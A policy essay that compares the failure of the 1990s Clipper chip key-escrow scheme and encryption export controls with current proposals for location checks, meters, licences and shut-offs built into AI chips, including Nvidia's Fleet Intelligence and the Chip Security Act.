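Defenders of key escrow first argued that police would need legal authority to get a key, as they did for an ordinary wiretap. Comey made the same point in an October 2014 speech, when he said the FBI wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, not a secret back door. But that requirement would restrain honest officials, not a thief who had the key. Philip Zimmermann also told the Senate in 1996 that a democracy sometimes elects very bad people, and that an infrastructure built for lawful surveillance would still be there when that happened.

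Splitting each key between two agencies was a direct defense against dishonest insiders. Abelson and colleagues accepted that it reduced the risk, but thought it would at least double the key holders' costs. Splitting also protected the key only until police needed it. Someone then had to put the parts together, and a thief could attack the place where that happened. The demand for quick access made the keys harder to protect, since the safest way to keep a very valuable secret is offline, with several people who must each agree to release their part.

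Few foreign customers would buy a telephone whose keys were held in Washington. In his interview with Jarvis and Martin, Baker suggested that a company selling in Turkey could leave the keys there, subject to Turkish court orders. He thought nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim that escrowed products would not sell abroad, and that the NSA could hardly contradict it because nobody relied on the agency for market studies.

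The idea was close to official policy, since the White House's July 1996 proposal already described an international system in which each country set its own rules for access. National escrow might have satisfied a Turkish bank and Turkish police, but it would have done much less for the NSA, which wanted to read foreign traffic without asking foreign courts.

Key escrow also works badly for people and messages that cross borders. Abelson and colleagues asked in 2015 whether a message between the United States and China would need keys held by both governments, and whether one government could get access without the other's consent. If every country required its own key in devices sold there, travellers would still bring in devices with foreign keys, and travellers were among the people terrorism investigators most wanted to watch. Installing a key at the border would require visitors to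 let foreign border guards load software onto their phones. Governments would also have to decide which countries' courts to trust.

Some defenders cited the Key Recovery Alliance as proof that the technology was practical. Abelson and colleagues replied in 1998 that its members were building products for narrow uses, such as a company's own stored files, where the buyer could weigh the risk and wanted the benefit. They agreed that small systems were not hard to build, but wrote that by the middle of that year neither industry nor government had produced a design that met both the government's demands and users' needs for security at a reasonable cost.

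### A voluntary control

Even if the engineers had solved all of these problems, people who wanted to avoid the police could have bought other encryption, because Clipper was "strictly voluntary" for private users, in NIST's words. At a hearing in 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether any sophisticated criminal or terrorist would choose the one code for which the American government held the keys when many others were on sale.

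The administration hoped that government purchases would make Clipper the standard and that most people, including criminals, would use whatever encryption came with the telephone. Freeh later defended key recovery on the same grounds. The hope was reasonable, since many criminals are careless and most buyers never choose a cipher. But a standard product has to appeal to ordinary buyers, and Clipper was expensive, secret, available from a single supplier and incompatible with other equipment. When NIST invited public comments on the proposal, 2 of the 320 it received were favourable. AT&T was the only company to make a complete product based on the chip, and the Justice Department was the only large buyer of its telephones.

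The FBI had seen the weakness before the government announced the chip. In a classified 1992 report, it argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. A ban would have given police grounds to act against anyone they found using an unapproved product, although it could not have removed the programs already in circulation. The administration never obtained a ban. In 1994, Congress required telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap, but exempted them from decrypting a customer's calls unless they had supplied the encryption and could undo it. The government had abandoned escrow by the end of the decade.

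### Secrecy and built-in controls

Some of these weaknesses arose because Clipper was sold to keep conversations secret, and a spare key undermines that secrecy. A speed limiter on a lorry, by contrast, does not make its cargo easier to steal. Forward secrecy is a problem only for a control that must be able to recover past communications. A control that acts openly does not have to hide its use from the owner, who can then complain about misuse. Rules for sharing access between countries would also be simpler if the control revealed nothing about what the user was doing.

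The availability of free substitutes mattered most, and it too was specific to encryption. Blaze and the other critics could point to free programs that did the same job as the chip on any computer. A built-in control on a product that is hard to make and has only a few suppliers does not face such competition until another maker appears.

Other weaknesses would affect any control inside equipment that its target owns, including the features some people propose for AI chips. The owner can test the device as often as he likes, as Blaze did. The device can check only what is available to it, so a Clipper chip accepted a false field because it had no access to the sender's unit key. Strict penalties for suspicious behaviour give attackers a way to disable honest users' equipment. A hardware flaw is also expensive to repair after the chips have been sold. Blaze's stronger checksum would have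 been easy to specify in 1992, but by 1994 it meant redesigning a line of products.

Any system that lets an authority unlock or disable many devices also depends on a few secrets, and a thief who obtains them gains the authority's power. Splitting the secrets and keeping them offline is easier when nobody needs an answer within two hours, so a government whose control can wait days for a decision could use safeguards that police demands ruled out for Clipper. It would still have to persuade foreign buyers that it would not use the control against them, and keep uncontrolled equipment off the market. The second task looked manageable in 1993 because one company made the telephone that worried the police, and it agreed to recall it.

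## Control features built into AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into an AI chip that reports or limits where or how people use the chip. Political interest in these features comes mostly from export enforcement. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of them, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Officials can attach conditions to a sale, but they have little way of knowing afterwards whether the buyer complies.

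### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a reply that only a secret key stored inside it could produce. The server times the reply. The signal has to travel there and back, so if the reply takes time *t*, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres.

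Suppose a company has permission to keep its chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from the server in Singapore. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a reply from Kuala Lumpur needs at least 3 milliseconds and might take 5 over real cables. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there could not reply in under 17 milliseconds even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a 5-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen.

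Because the number is random, a smuggler cannot prepare the reply in advance. Passing the signal through an accomplice in Kuala Lumpur only adds time. A congested network also adds time, and can make a chip that has not been smuggled look further away than it is. A slow reply is therefore a reason to ask the owner where the chip is, not proof that it is in China.

Servers could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, reports an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Supporters say the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles. A single server could guarantee that only if the reply came within about half a millisecond, so it would have to be close to the chip.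 Export officials, however, mostly need to know which country the chip is in.

In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips. It estimates the chips' location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data centre chips.

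### Meters, licences and shut-offs

A location check does not detect what a chip is computing, so a developer training a forbidden model in an approved building would pass. Usage reporting is meant to fill that gap by recording how much computation a chip has done or what kind.

Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations and the data passing in and out. Ansari considers these counters a weak basis for enforcement, because engineers built them for debugging and software can access them. Ansari also describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor could then prove to a regulator that a training run had stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing the weights or the training data.

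A chip with a renewable licence keeps working only while it holds a valid permission signed with an authority's secret key. Another design by Petrie spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each controls some circuitry that the chip needs and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A block whose allowance runs out introduces errors until the authority tops it up. The blocks would use under 40,000 transistors each, and together about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. In a gentler scheme from RAND, an American research institute, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way.

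A remote shut-off lets somebody other than the owner disable the chip. An authority could send a command to do this, but the owner could avoid receiving it by keeping the chip off the Internet. Several of the designs Ansari reviews instead use licences that must be renewed, because the chip then stops working by itself if renewals don't arrive. Any authority that issues renewals can therefore shut off the chip by withholding them, even if it never intends to.

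Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists as a product or working prototype. A "near-term" one needs engineering work but no new scientific discoveries. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. All the mechanisms rated currently deployable work from outside the chip. They include cloud companies' billing records, electricity metering, inspections and export controls.

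| Feature | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by reply time | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Prototypes on the H100; Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Proof of what a chip has run | Requires R&D | The H100 can vouch for its own software, but not for a job spread over many chips |
| Tamper-resistant meter | Requires R&D | Ordinary counters |
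| Renewable licence | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D against hostile governments | Paid unlocking of features on ordinary processors |
| Off-switch within the circuits | Requires R&D | Published designs |
| Remote shut-off across borders | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Proposals |
| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative | Proposals |
| Joint approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative | Proposals |

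Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Location checking now looks further along than the table suggests, at least for owners who cooperate. The mechanisms that could reveal or stop a hidden training run are much less advanced. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A location check that needs only a software update could start much sooner, on chips that customers already own.

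### The H20 and Nvidia's appeal to Clipper

In May 2025 American senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. That summer China's Internet regulator questioned Nvidia over allegations that its H20 chip contained tracking and remote shut-off features. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits. Chinese officials warned the company not to add tracking and spoke of "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", Vietnam Star reported.

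Nvidia answered both governments in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the company's chips contain any such feature and argues that they never should. Nvidia's main objection is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, which hostile actors could find and use. It points out that governments and industry worked together to remove the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown after researchers discovered them. It calls Clipper a policy and technical failure that left centralised vulnerabilities and undermined users' confidence.

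This account of Clipper combines two separate criticisms. Blaze's attack let dishonest users block police access, but it did not expose anyone's calls to strangers. Abelson and colleagues objected to a central store of valuable secrets, and their objection is the one that helps Nvidia's case, since it would apply to any authority able to stop chips around the world.

Nvidia accepted optional software that customers control, such as tools for monitoring performance. It compared a hardwired shut-off to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* reports that the company repeated its assurance about kill switches when it launched Fleet Intelligence four months later. The tool has no shut-off, but for many foreign cloud companies it is no longer optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of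 AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

An August 2025 version of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a feature that "permits location verification" on each covered chip before export. The rule would also cover resale and transfers within a foreign country. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill allowed only 180 days and would require licence holders to tell the department if a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with.

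The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers the Clipper comparison in *The Chip Security Act* by naming three differences. A location check can be a software update, but Clipper needed a special chip. Clipper was designed to let police read users' data, which the location check cannot read. Clipper also used a secret cipher, whereas chip companies would run the location checks themselves and contact the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

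The group also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, shut-offs and spyware, but the text it quotes is weaker. It says that the law "may not be construed as requiring" a feature that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That stops officials from using this law to demand a shut-off, but does not forbid anyone to build one. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, says that the Commerce Department would have to study additional methods against smuggling, which could lead to further controls.

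Industry also objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review. Nvidia now requires some customers to use a location tool, which largely settles the question of basic feasibility, but not how well such a tool works against an owner who tries to deceive it.

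Under the drafted bill, exporters could comply through site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, so they may not need location-tracking technology. In the toughest option, the chip would signal its location when it came online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The other two options suit military and other secure sites that keep their computers off the Internet, but they rely on paperwork and visits.

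The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by voice vote on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, a step Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

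### What a stolen secret would expose

Anyone who stole a Clipper chip's unit key could decrypt every recorded call the chip had encrypted, and the owner could do nothing afterwards to make those calls private again.

Location checks involve no secret of that kind. Someone who broke into the system would learn roughly where the chips were, which could matter to an army but rarely to a commercial data centre. A smuggler who copied the secret key out of one chip could make that chip seem to be somewhere else, but this wouldn't harm other owners.

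Usage reports are closer to escrow because they contain information an owner may want to hide. They could show a rival when a laboratory was training and on what scale. The CAIS Action Fund observes that data centres already record each chip's power use and temperature, which could reveal much the same information. A leak of usage reports would still be far less harmful than a leak of escrowed keys, because the reports need not contain the model's weights or the data.

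The danger with licences and shut-offs is that chips stop working. An attacker who disabled the renewal service could halt every chip whose licence then expired. NVIDIA says its chips are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, though most of these machines probably need far less powerful chips than the proposals cover. The concern applies more to data centres, which hospitals also rely on. A stoppage is obvious immediately, unlike the theft of a key that decrypts someone's calls, and the authority can reverse it unless the chip has destroyed part of itself, as some designs allow.

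The length of the licence determines how serious a failure of the renewal service would be. With one-year licences, most chips would keep working through a month-long failure, but a stolen chip might also work for up to a year. One-week licences would cut off smugglers quickly but make even a short failure dangerous. The authority could choose a length in between, because it would not face the two-hour deadline that police wanted for access to escrowed keys.

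### Choice and compulsion

Private users could avoid Clipper by using a free encryption program. AI chips have to be manufactured, and according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made the advanced types as of 2023. Buyers who dislike the controls can still turn to older chips, smuggled chips, or chips from Chinese makers. As long as those alternatives are scarce or much slower, the objection that defeated Clipper, that users could choose something else, applies only weakly to all four kinds of chip control.

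Scarcity also changes how buyers respond to control features. International Computer Concepts, an American supplier of Nvidia equipment with a hub in Malaysia, told a trade magazine that the new export rules were "another hurdle" but that it would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). One supplier is weak evidence, but its willingness contrasts with the response to Clipper, which few buyers ever saw a reason to accept.

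Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope that tracking will make export approvals easier. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed rewrite of the bill, suggests that built-in checks could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. The Clipper chip offered exporters a similar bargain, but foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere and had little reason to choose Clipper.

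Unlike Clipper, the bill's requirement would be compulsory, but only for exported chips. It would not affect an American developer hiding a training run from its own government on chips kept in the United States. Nvidia's requirement covers only foreign cloud companies.

### Who has to trust whom

Clipper's users had to trust two American agencies with the means to decrypt their calls. The location scheme requires much less trust from foreign buyers, but H20 buyers in China had reason to be nervous before anyone had shown that the chip contained a control at all. Such suspicion does not depend on what a feature actually does, and Nvidia could not dispel it just by publishing a denial. Open-source code can help because outsiders can inspect it, as they can with Fleet Intelligence but could not with Clipper's cipher.

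The American government has to trust chip companies to report their own customers. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Yet the group also presents company control of the checks as a safeguard against state surveillance. If both points are right, as they may be, the bill protects customers' privacy but somewhat weakens enforcement. An independent auditor could ease the problem without giving the state live access to the data.

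Even a company that wants to report smuggling can miss it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that when press reports raised possible diversion by a company called Megaspeed, he had not believed it was sending chips to China (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Trust is hardest to establish for licences and shut-offs. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on chips that Washington could stop would give Washington leverage over it. Ansari says the main objection to remote disablement is political, since many states would refuse to accept it. Some proposals would divide the power among several governments, much as Clipper divided each key between two agencies.

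Dividing the power to disable chips among governments protects owners only under some voting rules. If all the governments must agree before a chip is shut down, one friendly government can protect its owner. If they must all approve each renewal, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign, which makes owners less secure. A majority rule falls in between, but no country could be sure of being in the majority. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this power.

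### A chip in the owner's hands

Owners of AI chips can disconnect them, refuse to install software updates, or open the chips with laboratory equipment. They can also study the chips at leisure, as Blaze studied his Clipper cards. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's processors, which are supposed to keep secrets even from the computer's owner. If a cipher fixed in the circuitry becomes obsolete, the maker has to replace the hardware.

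A large training run needs many chips, which gives the authorities one advantage they did not have over encryption users. If an owner has to open and alter each chip by hand, defeating the control on 100,000 chips takes 100,000 operations, some of which will ruin the chip. If a software change is enough, the first success can spread to all of them with almost no effort, much as Blaze expected his modified program to spread. Blocking software attacks is therefore very useful, even if a determined laboratory can still break a single chip.

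Ansari recommends controls that reveal tampering rather than prevent it, like the seals international nuclear inspectors put on equipment. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows to look further. The approach suits location checks and meters in countries that admit inspectors. With such controls, an owner can defeat a check only by creating something suspicious, such as a group of chips that have stopped responding.

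Most control features built into AI chips would do little about chips already in a country that refuses inspections. A location check can at most show that they are missing, and the owner can ignore a demand for usage reports. Only a licence that expires could still stop the chips from working. The people holding them would have the strongest reason to break that control, and a government's laboratories might help.

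## Why governments reversed the policy

A control can also fail because the government changes its mind. In the summer of 1996 the United States still treated strong encryption as a munition and was pressing its allies to adopt key escrow. By the end of 2000 it had given up escrow and was letting companies sell encryption of any strength to almost any private buyer abroad.

### The National Research Council's advice

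A National Research Council committee studied encryption policy at the request of Congress and reported in 1996. Thirteen of its 16 members had clearance to see classified material. They concluded that this material mattered for particular operations but not for the broad argument, so the public could debate the policy without it. This weakened the position of officials who answered critics by citing evidence they could not show.

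The National Research Council advised that no law should stop Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It thought a ban on encryption without spare keys would be largely unenforceable, because users could encrypt a message before feeding it into an approved device, or keep files on a remote computer that nobody else knew about. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that a file contained encrypted data, because compressed data can look similar.

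The council wanted the government to relax export controls but keep some of them, and its case for relaxing them rested partly on national security. As long as American companies supplied most of the world's software, American officials could find out how it worked. If the controls drove customers to foreign suppliers, officials would lose that knowledge, and foreign governments might pressure their own companies to sell weak encryption to Americans. The council therefore recommended making products that used 56-bit DES easy to export, provided that vendors gave the government full technical details, including source code if necessary.

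The council also thought policy moved too slowly for the market. Officials had made no significant change to the export rules since 1992, while companies had brought out several generations of products. It warned that companies would make some sacrifices for the police and intelligence agencies but would resist demands far out of line with what customers wanted, which could leave the agencies worse off than under a moderate policy. The council expected DES's 56-bit keys to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only rich and determined organisations could search that many keys, but the EFF did so two years later.

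Tech Monitor reported that the committee opposed aggressive promotion of escrow but thought pilot projects were worth running. Vice President Gore described his October 1996 offer on 56-bit exports as broadly consistent with the council's advice. But Gore made such exports depend on escrow, a condition the council had not set.

### Allies decline to join

Key recovery needed other governments' help, because an American product with a spare key would be hard to sell wherever rivals offered products without one. In early 1996 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 29 members were mostly rich countries, asked experts to draft common guidelines on encryption. The United States lobbied for the guidelines to endorse escrow. France supported this, as Britain did at first, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds, according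 to Jarvis and Martin.

OECD members adopted the guidelines in March 1997, in the *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997). Under the sixth principle, national policies "may allow lawful access" to readable text or to keys, and the OECD described the guidelines as reflecting its members' diversity of views. The text is therefore milder than some accounts of it. Kehl and colleagues call it a statement against escrow, and Marc Rotenberg, who ran the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, remembered it as an explicit rejection. Each country remained free to adopt escrow, but the United States did not get the common commitment it needed.

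That October the European Commission (1997), which proposes European Union law, went further in a policy paper. It argued that regulation could not wholly prevent criminals from using encryption, and it reported industry's strong objections to escrow and key recovery. It expected electronic commerce to drive much of the growth of the information society, but wrote that people who feared monitoring "may prefer remaining in the anonymous off-line world".

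France and Britain then changed their policies. France had restricted its citizens' use of encryption, which the United States never did. In January 1999 its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that people could freely use keys of up to 128 bits instead of 40. In Britain, the Labour government elected in 1997 backed away from mandatory key escrow. The Electronic Communications Act 2000 gave ministers no power to make anyone deposit a key with a third party. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, passed the same year, let the authorities order a particular person to hand over a key or the readable text. That power doesn't require a store of everybody's keys, but it is little use against someone who would rather go to prison than comply.

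### Bills in both directions

Members of Congress introduced bills to strengthen the controls and bills to abolish them. Several of the bills favouring escrow would have treated the Internet as a foreign destination, in effect making it illegal to post an encryption program online. Senator Conrad Burns's Pro-CODE bill would have prohibited mandatory escrow. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced in March 1996, would also have lifted most export limits.

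Jim Dempsey, a former House committee lawyer who later worked for a pro-encryption policy group, told Jarvis and Martin that most members were not deeply engaged and did not claim to understand the issue. Some of industry's strongest supporters represented rural districts and saw the Internet as a way to overcome distance. None of the bills became law, but the SAFE Act eventually had 258 sponsors in the 435-member House, a majority, though 32 short of the two thirds needed to override a president's veto.

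In 1998 a panel of presidential advisers, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, strengthened the case for change by reporting that the controls had a "palpable" commercial effect. Business customers had encryption on their checklists and rejected products without it. American software companies had begun encouraging foreign partners to add foreign encryption to American programs. The panel thought the policy had helped German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli encryption companies develop their skills.

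### Relaxation in four steps

Gore's offer was due to expire at the end of 1998, and the EFF had just shown that even 56 bits were too few. The administration eased the rules that September instead of letting the 40-bit limit return. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the requirement for key recovery plans for 56-bit products and let companies sell encryption of unlimited strength to certain industries.

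In August 1999 the advisory panel recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits. On 16 September the administration abolished limits on key length for private buyers in all but seven countries. The Bureau of Export Administration published the detailed rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, in January 2000.

| Date | What companies could newly export | What still applied |
|---|---|---|
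| January 1997 | 56-bit products, for two years | A government review and a promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise; any strength to foreign subsidiaries, banks, health organisations and online merchants | Review, and licences for most other strong products |
| January 2000 | Any strength to private buyers; retail products to governments too; published source code | Review of most products, reports on some sales, licences for other sales to governments |
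| October 2000 | Nearly any product to any buyer in 23 countries, mostly European | A review request by the time of export, and the January conditions elsewhere |

Under the January rule, a company no longer had to wait for permission and could ship to private buyers 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials told it otherwise. Published source code did not need a review, and programmers only had to email the government a copy or the web address.

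The government kept the embargo on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and still required licences for selling specialised products to most foreign governments. When a reporter asked why at the press briefing on the September announcement, Commerce Secretary William Daley mentioned foreign policy, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, added, "Because we insisted on it." Hamre also said the government wanted reports on products that had already left the country because its agencies needed to know what people were using so that they could develop tools to deal with it. The remaining controls thus gave the agencies information about strong encryption but no longer kept it from most foreigners.

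The government's attitude to foreign competition shifted considerably after the president's 1996 order. In October 2000, after the European Union eased encryption exports among 23 countries that year, the Department of Commerce (2000) relaxed its own rules for the same group so that American companies would not be at a disadvantage.

### What officials said about their motives

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre denied that market and corporate pressure had driven the September 1999 decision. He said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had written the first draft of the new strategy because the department was the largest single user of computer networks and needed strong encryption itself. He also thought the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, were so complex that they led to mistakes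 and security risks.

Hamre insisted that the new approach was not a relaxation. Attorney General Janet Reno said that it "substantially relaxes export controls", then answered no when a reporter asked whether it relaxed restrictions. She acknowledged that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. The administration asked Congress to fund an FBI technical centre to help police deal with encryption, but the bill gave police no new power to obtain evidence.

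Hamre's account is compatible with strong outside pressure. He told reporters that the SAFE Act would have removed the reviews and reports the Defense Department considered essential, and that he had asked the chairmen of two House committees to protect the department from such legislation. An agency that expected to lose everything in Congress had good reason to draft a compromise that kept what it valued most. Trade groups were pleased with the result. Ed Black, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the administration seemed to have "finally made a substantive change in policy", according to Computerworld New Zealand's *US relaxes encryption controls* (1999).

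### Jarvis and Martin's interviews

To find out why key escrow failed, Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people for interviews and spoke to 11 of them by video between January and March 2021. The 11 included two former NSA officials, the White House and Commerce Department officials who had worked on the policy, an adviser to the FBI, industry representatives and campaigners. They asked everyone the same questions and weighed four explanations: the spread of public knowledge about encryption, the court cases, the deadlock in Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales.

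The interviewees thought public knowledge had little direct influence on the reversal, mainly because few people used PGP. Dempsey, though, thought the 1997 paper by Abelson and colleagues had stopped officials from simply asking the public to trust them. None of the 11 interviewees considered Congress the deciding factor.

Officials disagreed about how much the court cases mattered. Bruce McConnell, of the White House, recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the cases as relevant to escrow. But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the "main driver" and also pointed to public anger about privacy. He did not think industry had much influence, though Jarvis and Martin doubt that he was well placed to observe its lobbying, since he worked in the part of the agency that protects information.

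Most of the others stressed the role of industry. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and Dorothy Denning, the FBI's adviser, thought it had perhaps played the largest part. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former lawyer, described how Microsoft worked through trade associations and supported civil liberties groups. He thought privacy campaigners could not have won alone, but that Silicon Valley and the privacy movement usually win when they work together. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security recalled President Clinton telling him at a fundraising event in late 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution.

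Dempsey recalled that companies said foreigners would not trust American products with spare keys, and that this claim became "an almost immovable object" whether or not it was true.

Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's objections were most likely decisive. The interviews support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Only George dismissed industry's influence, but some other interviewees did not call it decisive either. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, denied there was a single cause, Baker credited an alliance, and Rotenberg emphasised the OECD and the court rulings. Four fifths of the people approached did not take part, and the 11 interviewees included no FBI official or member of Congress. Their memories were old and could be self-serving. Bidzos, for instance, thought his own network's lobbying had made the difference.

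The study also explains the end of key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin place in late 1997, but not the end of most export controls two years later. By September 1999 an appeals court had ruled for Daniel Bernstein, though it later withdrew the opinion. The January 2000 rule freed published source code, which Bernstein had sued to publish but which was worth little to companies that sold finished software. The courts may well have mattered more to that part of the reversal. The government said the rule took account of open-source development, in which programmers share their code.

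The four explanations are also connected. Industry had the influence in Washington, but its warning that it would lose sales to foreign competitors was persuasive only because published research let foreigners build good products and allied governments refused to impose escrow. If Germany, Britain and Japan had all required escrow, an American company would have lost few customers by including it.

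The government kept controls that cost exporters little, such as the embargo on seven states. It gave up controls that set security agencies against a large export industry when allies would not share the cost. Controls on AI could be abandoned in the same way, so it matters who would oppose them and who would defend them.

### Chip sellers and their customers

Chip companies have a similar interest to the software companies of the 1990s. Nvidia and its trade association have resisted built-in controls, and the government has loosened its limits on sales. On 13 January 2026 it began considering licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the best, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable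 chips its own factories would make that year. The H20, the best chip that Chinese companies could previously buy legally, was about a sixth as powerful as the H200.

The chip licences resemble the compromise of 2000, since companies may sell if they submit to checks. Sellers must identify the users and prevent resale, but Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit this inside China, where buyers can move chips or hide behind shell companies. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory so that the United States can collect a 25 per cent tariff. The government therefore earns money from the exports it is supposed to restrain, which it did not do when it controlled encryption.

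Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The National Research Council made a similar argument in 1996, when it wanted the world to keep using American software. Tang and Tran think the hope is misplaced, because Beijing still wants its own industry and has reportedly made companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones. In their view, the H200 helps Chinese laboratories now without giving Washington lasting influence over them.

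Chip sellers, however, have fewer allies than software companies did. Export rules gave American customers weaker encryption, so banks and other buyers wanted the same change as the sellers. American buyers of AI chips, by contrast, compete with Chinese buyers for a limited supply, so export limits can help American AI companies get chips and slow their Chinese rivals. An H200 exporter must certify that its sales will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users.

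Privacy campaigners have less reason to join the chip makers, because an export limit on data-centre chips does not expose anyone's messages. They might join if governments began monitoring cloud customers closely. Tang and Tran warn that officials trying to catch people who split a large job into many small rentals could end up watching researchers and start-ups too.

Congress has also changed sides. In the 1990s a House majority sponsored a bill to loosen encryption controls that the White House wanted to keep. In 2026 the White House allowed H200 sales while members of Congress tried to add location checks and tighter chip limits to the annual defence bill. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who rent American chips over the Internet. Chip companies that want looser rules must therefore persuade a Congress that is moving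 towards tighter ones.

### Laboratories that ask for limits

Some AI companies have called for limits on their own products. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the laboratories would revise the limits over time. By contrast, the software companies in Jarvis and Martin's account lobbied for fewer restrictions, and none asked for stricter ones on the grounds that encryption was dangerous.

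On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, putting into practice a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September.

The Key Recovery Alliance is a reason for caution about AI companies' promises of safety teams and audits. Support for key recovery cost the alliance's members little because the government dropped its demand before any of them had to sell an escrowed product. Safety teams and audits are also cheap for large AI companies, and a company could keep its promises while opposing any law that stopped it from training a larger model.

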